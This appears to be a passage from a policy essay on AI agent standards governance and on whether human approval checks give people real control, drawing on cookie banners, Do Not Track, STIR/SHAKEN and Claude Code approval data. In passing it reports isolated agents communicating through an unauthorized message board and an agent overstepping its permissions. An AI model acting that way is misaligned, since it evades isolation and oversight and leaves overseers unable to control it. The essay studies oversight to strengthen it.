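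None of the 44 is well known mainly for research on AI safety. Some names are obscure, so the number of public-interest members could be higher. Some of the companies, including Anthropic, employ safety researchers, but not to represent the public. The Gates Foundation is a philanthropic Gold member and can run for the shared board seat. But none of the eight people on the technical committee represents a civil-society group, and none of MCP's voting maintainers appears to work for one.

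It is harder to count whose interests are represented at the IETF because people take part as individuals. Attendance lists show employers, but an engineer from a large company may care deeply about privacy, and a consultant may be working for an undisclosed client.

### Fees, time, skill and late invitations

Membership fees are probably the smallest barrier. A campaign group can join the Agentic AI Foundation, propose a change to MCP and follow the IETF's mailing lists without paying. FIDO is the main exception.

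Time is a much larger obstacle. If each of the foundation's seven working groups met for an hour every two weeks and each meeting took two hours of preparation, following all seven would take more than ten hours a week. A group interested in human control would also need to follow MCP, A2A, FIDO, the OpenID Foundation and the IETF. Flanagan adds ISO, IEEE, OASIS and the UN's telecommunications agency to the list of bodies working on parts of the problem, and remarks that new groups seem to appear almost weekly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites a data set of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. A company can assign several engineers to the few standards that affect its products, but most campaign groups have at most one technologist.

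The work also requires technical skill. A useful comment on a delegation token has to show which field is missing and what would break if designers added it. MCP's rules require a working prototype, not just pseudocode or a design document. People who can build a prototype can usually earn more at the companies that already have votes.

Public-interest groups also arrived late. Every founding member of the foundation was a company, as were nearly all the members that joined in February. When the first associates joined in May 2026, MCP had already gone through four versions and the working groups had been meeting for about three months. The Center for Democracy & Technology's membership was announced two weeks after the July version, the protocol's largest revision so far. *A Stronger Voice* (Pineda, 2026), written for the foundation, reports that even some paying members who had practical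 experience and wanted to contribute found it unclear how to do so.

### The human rights group at the IETF's sister body

The longest-running attempt to bring public-interest concerns into internet engineering is a human rights research group in the Internet Research Task Force, which does longer-term research alongside the IETF. Niels ten Oever, then at the free-speech organisation Article 19, proposed the group with others in 2014.

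The group gave campaigners a regular place at IETF meetings. It produced the questions for designers in RFC 8280 and later revised them. Volunteers used these questions to review draft protocols. Some people from civil society also gained senior positions. Mallory Knodel served on the Internet Architecture Board while at the Center for Democracy & Technology.

The group has had much less success in changing protocols, since working groups are free to ignore its advice. It is hard to name a widely used protocol that clearly changed because of its reviews. The IETF's strongest decision in favour of privacy, its 2014 policy against mass surveillance, came before the group existed and followed the Snowden disclosures. In that case, a public scandal persuaded engineers who already had influence. This may work better than outside review, though nobody can plan for it.

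### The dispute over copy protection at W3C

In 2013 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, joined W3C to oppose Encrypted Media Extensions, a proposal written by engineers from Google, Microsoft and Netflix. It gave web pages a standard way to work with copy-protection software in the browser, so that people could watch protected films without installing a plug-in.

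EFF's main concern was a US law that makes it illegal to break copy protection, in many cases even for a lawful purpose. A researcher who found a security flaw in the new component, or a developer who adapted a video for blind viewers, might be sued. EFF eventually offered a compromise under which W3C could publish the standard if its members promised not to use that law against people doing legitimate work. W3C already had a similar rule under which members promise not to charge for patents needed to use a standard.

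The members did not agree, and in July 2017 Berners-Lee approved the standard without the promise. He argued that protected video would otherwise move into separate apps, where users would have less privacy. EFF gathered enough support to appeal the decision to a vote of the members, the first such appeal in W3C's history. The appeal lost by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. W3C published the standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned the same day.

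EFF had a vote, a specific proposal and the support of almost a third of the members who took part, but it still got no binding protection for researchers. This was partly because the main browsers had been shipping the feature for years, and the companies would probably have continued without W3C's approval. A public-interest group with a vote in an agent standards body could face the same difficulty if the largest companies had already deployed a feature it opposed.

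EFF forced the companies to defend the proposal in public, and its objections remain on record. It gave up its vote on later W3C standards when it resigned, but staying might have made the decision seem more widely accepted than it was.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

People who build agents know things that campaigners may not, such as how soon users stop reading approval prompts. A proposal that the largest companies refuse to implement is also unlikely to protect anyone. MCP's requirement for a prototype excludes some outsiders, but it also blocks big companies' bad ideas.

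Including every interested group can also prevent a standard from being finished. In 2011, W3C started a group to define "Do Not Track", a signal that browser users could send to ask websites not to track them. Advertisers, browser makers, academics and privacy groups took part, but they could not agree on what websites had to do when they received it. The main American advertising alliance left in 2013, and W3C closed the group in 2019 because too few websites honoured the signal. A smaller group might have finished sooner, but without the advertisers' support its standard might have had no more effect.

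A large membership also doesn't guarantee that anyone on a standards committee represents the public. In 2007 more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined Sweden's national committee shortly before it voted on making Microsoft's document format an ISO standard. The Swedish institute annulled the result because one company had voted twice, but the new members had broken no rule by joining so late. The format became an ISO standard the next year.

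These are good arguments against giving every interested group a veto, but weaker ones against giving consumers a few voting seats, or against public funding for engineers who work on their behalf, which the EU already provides in a limited way. Neither measure would have to slow the work much.

Under the present rules, a campaign group with one good engineer would probably achieve more by writing a proposal for MCP, as Arcade's engineers did, than by joining the foundation as an associate. It could realistically propose that clients acting for a person be required to support elicitation. The group would still need a working group to sponsor the proposal and at least five votes from maintainers whose employers might have to change their products.

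## Whether built-in human checks keep people in control

If the campaign group succeeded, every MCP client acting for a person would have to be able to ask that person questions. Users would then have a formal say over more of what their agents do, but they would gain real control only if they considered the questions carefully and the companies at the other end had to accept their answers.

### The argument about gradual disempowerment

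Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over economies, cultures and governments without any AI system seizing power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to educate its citizens, and soldiers drawn from the population may refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

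If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would need people less and so have less reason to serve them. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to faster rivals. Those rivals could then spend their profits lobbying for rules that suited them.

A standard that requires human authority might slow this process. Suppose every bank refused company payments above £10,000 without a named manager's signature. No company could gain an advantage by removing the manager, because its rivals would face the same delay. A person would also still have to consent to these payments, even when the work no longer required one.

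But a required signature gives the manager much less power than a strike gives a workforce, because a company can replace one signatory more easily than all its workers at once. It could pay someone to approve everything, or have the manager rely on a summary from the same AI that proposed the payment. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome in politics, where elections continue but politicians depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. They expect rules requiring human oversight to be mostly stopgaps. The more such a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may grow faster.

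Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the conflict and organised resistance that could reverse the trend. The criticism is fair, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that economic pressure would also weaken the political and cultural means of resisting. Neither side has much direct evidence, because AI has not yet replaced most human work anywhere.

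Agent standards could supply some of the data needed to track human control. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much AI systems spend without human supervision. A payment protocol that records whether a person or an agent signed the final order, as AP2 does, would let card networks total this spending.

### Five conditions for a working check

A human check probably has to meet five conditions to give people real control:

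- The check is mandatory, so the action fails without it.
- People use it instead of switching it off or automating their answers.
- The person who answers understands the request.
- A refusal stops the action.
- Someone with power over the companies involved detects violations and penalises them.

Three older checks have been in use long enough to test these conditions. Two let people refuse online tracking, and the third requires telephone companies to vouch for their callers.

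### Do Not Track and its successor

W3C's members never agreed on what websites had to do when they received a Do Not Track signal, but most major browsers still let users send it by turning on a single setting. In DuckDuckGo's *The "Do Not Track" Setting Doesn't Stop You from Being Tracked*, a survey of 503 American adults in November 2018, 23.1 per cent said they had turned the setting on. Of those, 41.4 per cent did not know that websites could ignore it, as Google, Facebook and Twitter did. DuckDuckGo sells itself on privacy, but its search traffic supports the first figure, since 24.4 per cent of one day's requests carried the signal.

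The Do Not Track signal also lost authority when software made the choice for users. In 2012 Microsoft turned it on by default in Internet Explorer 10, and advertisers objected that it now expressed Microsoft's preference instead of the user's. According to PPC Land, a co-editor of the specification changed the widely used Apache web server to ignore the signal from that browser, though the change lasted only about a month. If an agent's maker marked purchases as "approved by user" by default, merchants would have a similar excuse to ignore the label.

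The successor, Global Privacy Control, is an equally simple signal with legal force. Since January 2021, California has required businesses to treat it as a valid opt-out from the sale or sharing of personal data, according to Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2025) in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* The state has reached settlements with companies under its privacy law, including one of $1.55 million with the health website Healthline. From January 2027, it will require browsers to offer such a signal.

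Even so, opting out changes little. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 popular websites from Californian internet addresses in late 2025. They made one round of visits without opting out and three using different opt-out methods, including Global Privacy Control. Each method only slightly reduced the loading of advertising material. The advertising industry has its own codes for passing on a visitor's choice, but 82.7 per cent of the advertisers never received one. These results suggest that a legal duty and a few settlements have not been enough to make refusal work reliably, though they do not prove that each site broke the law, because an advertiser can lawfully show an advert without selling the visitor's data.

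### Cookie banners in Europe

In the European Union, websites must get a visitor's consent before using tracking cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between sites. Almost everyone who uses the web there has answered these consent requests many times.

Repetition is part of the problem. Zimmeck and colleagues describe users who are tired of making the same decision on nearly every site, and consent banners designed to push them towards agreeing. In an experiment with 40 people, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) found that removing the "reject" button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

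Refusing has often had no effect either. Aziz and Wilson cite earlier studies in which between 40 and 92 per cent of European websites, depending on the sample, set tracking cookies before the visitor agreed. Some kept setting them after the visitor refused. Consent software also sometimes recorded a "yes" before the visitor answered. An MCP client that replies "accept" without asking its user would create the same false record of consent.

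### Signed telephone calls in the United States

Fraudsters often fake the number that appears on the phone of the person they are calling. To counter this, the US uses STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards under which the telephone company that puts a call on the network signs the caller's number and adds a grade of A, B or C. An A means that the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C means that it can vouch for neither. The receiving company checks the signature and can use the grade to decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam. The signature also identifies a company that can be held responsible for the call. US law has required large telephone companies to use the system since mid-2021.

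Five years later, many calls still arrive without a signature. In August 2026, a record 54.8 per cent of calls to TransNexus' customers arrived with one, according to the software company's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). The system works only on internet-based telephone networks, and smaller companies have been slower to replace their older equipment. TNS (2026), another supplier to the industry, found signatures on 85 per cent of traffic between the largest companies in 2025 but on only 17.5 per cent of traffic between smaller ones.

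The grades give some indication of whether a call is a robocall, an automated call that plays a recording. TransNexus classed 1.6 per cent of A-grade calls as robocalls, compared with 7.8 per cent of C-grade calls. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave 71 per cent of their calls an A.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telephone regulator, mainly blames a lack of detail about what a company must do before it awards an A. The technical standard lets each company decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number. Some companies that responded to the FCC pointed out that telephone companies earn money from the traffic they are supposed to screen. The makers of shopping agents may have a similar conflict of interest, because AP2 lets an agent's supplier sign on the user's behalf.

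YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reports 44.5 billion robocalls in the first ten months of 2025, just under 2 per cent more than in the same period a year earlier. This is weak evidence against STIR/SHAKEN, because the standards are meant to expose false caller numbers, not to reduce the number of calls. The total also includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders.

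### How people respond to agents' requests

The best recent data on agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

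Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself mean that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

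Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped only six that the automated check would have allowed, so adding a person to it would have raised the share blocked by 0.6 percentage points.

The testers were not protecting their own work, and people may be more careful when they have something to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published while making the automated check the default for most of its individual and team customers. In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. But these weaknesses would have to account for a very large gap, and the basic finding that people stop reading repeated requests is consistent with how they treat cookie banners.

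Many users had already stopped approving each command individually. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set a rule letting some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off. Anthropic did not publish how long people spent on each request, data that would help distinguish quick reading from no reading.

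People were much more willing to push back on plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude presented for approval. Some of those rejections were probably ordinary requests for changes unrelated to safety, but they suggest that people were at least reading the plans. A protocol that required approval for every action would therefore probably produce many approvals and little control. A few decisions about plans, spending limits and irreversible steps would be a better use of people's attention.

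The table compares the four checks against the five conditions.

| Check | Mandatory? | Used? | Understood? | Does refusal work? | Enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track | No | By about a quarter of users | Often not | Rarely | No |
| EU cookie consent | Yes | By almost everyone | Often not | Unreliably | In some cases |
| STIR/SHAKEN | Yes, with exemptions | On about half of calls | Companies apply the grades inconsistently | If the receiving company blocks the call | In some cases |
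| Claude Code's requests | No | Less and less | Often not | Usually | Not applicable |

Making a check mandatory helped it spread, but did not ensure that people understood it or that companies respected their answers. In Claude Code, by contrast, refusing a request to run a command normally stops it, but people rarely refuse.

Replacing those requests with software may well make programming safer. It also fits the pattern that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which each replacement of a human decision makes sense on its own, but people end up making fewer decisions overall.

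### What Article 14 requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with some of these weaknesses. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
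- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

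The article is unusually direct about understanding and refusal, but it requires that people be able to oversee a system without setting a minimum share of errors they must catch. A company could train its staff, install a stop button and still have overseers who miss most of the dangerous actions. Like the Act's rules on logs, the article does not cover most shopping and travel agents and does not yet apply.

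### Do law, market power and model behaviour matter more?

A field in a message cannot award damages, break up a dominant company or make a model behave well. Protocols also govern only the traffic that uses them. In August 2026, for example, the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board.

The contrast between Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control supports the view that law matters more than technical design. The two signals are technically almost the same, but companies were free to ignore Do Not Track and could face penalties for ignoring Global Privacy Control. Still, California needed a standard signal before it could require websites to obey one. Courts and regulators will similarly need some agreed form of proof if they want to hold companies to a user's instructions.

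Protocols can also limit a badly behaved agent when it needs something from an outsider. A bank that requires a valid mandate can refuse a payment from an agent without one, whatever the agent intends. But this requirement doesn't limit two agents that exchange messages on their operator's own machines.

Market power is a harder problem. A dominant agent maker could support every human check that the protocols define and still choose the default settings, the wording of each request and the options that users see. Protocol rules would give its users better records and clearer rights, but probably little bargaining power.

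### Could early mandates do harm?

A mandate can keep a poor design in place for years. When the FCC first required STIR/SHAKEN, it told companies to follow the versions of the standards current on 31 March 2020. In 2026 it was still asking whether to require the latest versions. European websites have needed consent for tracking cookies since a 2009 change to the law, and in November 2025 the European Commission was still only proposing rules that would let browsers answer for their users.

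Lawmakers could instead require a result, such as proof that lets a bank verify the buyer's decision, and leave the method to engineers. This would make better methods easier to adopt. But companies can more easily interpret a general rule in their own favour, as happened with A grades for telephone calls. A detailed rule with a fixed review date may be the better compromise.

Mandates can also favour large companies. If a check costs £200,000 a year, it adds 2p to each booking for a company with 10 million bookings and £2 for one with 100,000. Exempting small companies reduces that burden but creates a gap that fraudsters can use, and the FCC now wants to end several of its exemptions. Exempting small transactions would probably be safer, since a fraudster could not avoid the check on a large payment by moving to a smaller company.

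Surveillance is also a real risk. The FCC's proposals would require telephone companies to collect identity documents and citizenship details from the owners of the companies whose calls they accept. The FCC warns that collecting sensitive data without safeguards could create new risks. Even a privacy setting can help trackers. PPC Land reports that Apple removed Do Not Track from Safari in 2019 on the grounds that an unusual setting made a browser easier to recognise. These risks are a good reason to avoid permanent public identifiers, but a much weaker reason to avoid spending limits or stop buttons, which don't have to reveal who the user is.

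### Which hooks would be hardest to add later

Chan and colleagues take no position on which kinds of agent infrastructure to prioritise. One reasonable way to preserve human control is to start with the hooks that would be hardest to add later. The ratings below are rough judgements, based mainly on how many organisations would have to change at once.

| Accountability hook | Who would have to change | Difficulty of adding it later |
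|---|---|---|
| Approval requests in an agent's application | The application's maker | Low |
| A stop button | The agent's maker or operator | Low |
| Support for a server's questions in every MCP client | MCP's maintainers and all client makers | Moderate |
| A maximum amount and expiry date in every AP2 mandate | The FIDO Alliance, agent makers, wallets and merchants | Low now, high once unlimited mandates are common |
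| Linked audit records | Every company in a chain, though partial records have some value | High |
| A shared way to revoke a dangerous agent | Services that agree on whom to trust | High |
| Proof of an agent's principal | Issuers and the services that rely on them | High |
| A signed record of every delegation | Every agent in a chain | Very high |

Caller authentication suggests how slow it can be to add a check to an established standard. Engineers published the current version of the main protocol for internet telephone calls in 2002, and the standard for signing a caller's identity on top of it in 2018. Even with a legal mandate, little more than half of calls carried a signature in 2026. Agent developers may move faster because they can update software more easily than telephone companies can replace old networks, but they would also have to deal with chains in which some systems don't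 support the check.

The human checks that are easiest to add later mostly depend on someone paying attention at the right moment, which the Claude Code experiment suggests people do badly. Several of those that are harder to add later let a bank, an airline or a court act on a person's decision without that person watching every step. Audit records alone would not stop anything, but they would make it easier to penalise companies that ignored a refusal.

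Protocol designers could prepare for signed delegation records, the hardest of the built-in checks, without making them mandatory yet. They could define a field for the records now and require agents to pass on any record they receive unchanged, even if they cannot read it. A hotel or bank could then start demanding complete records for its riskiest transactions before every agent could check them. The designers would also have to test the field regularly with real records, because it could stop working if nobody used it.
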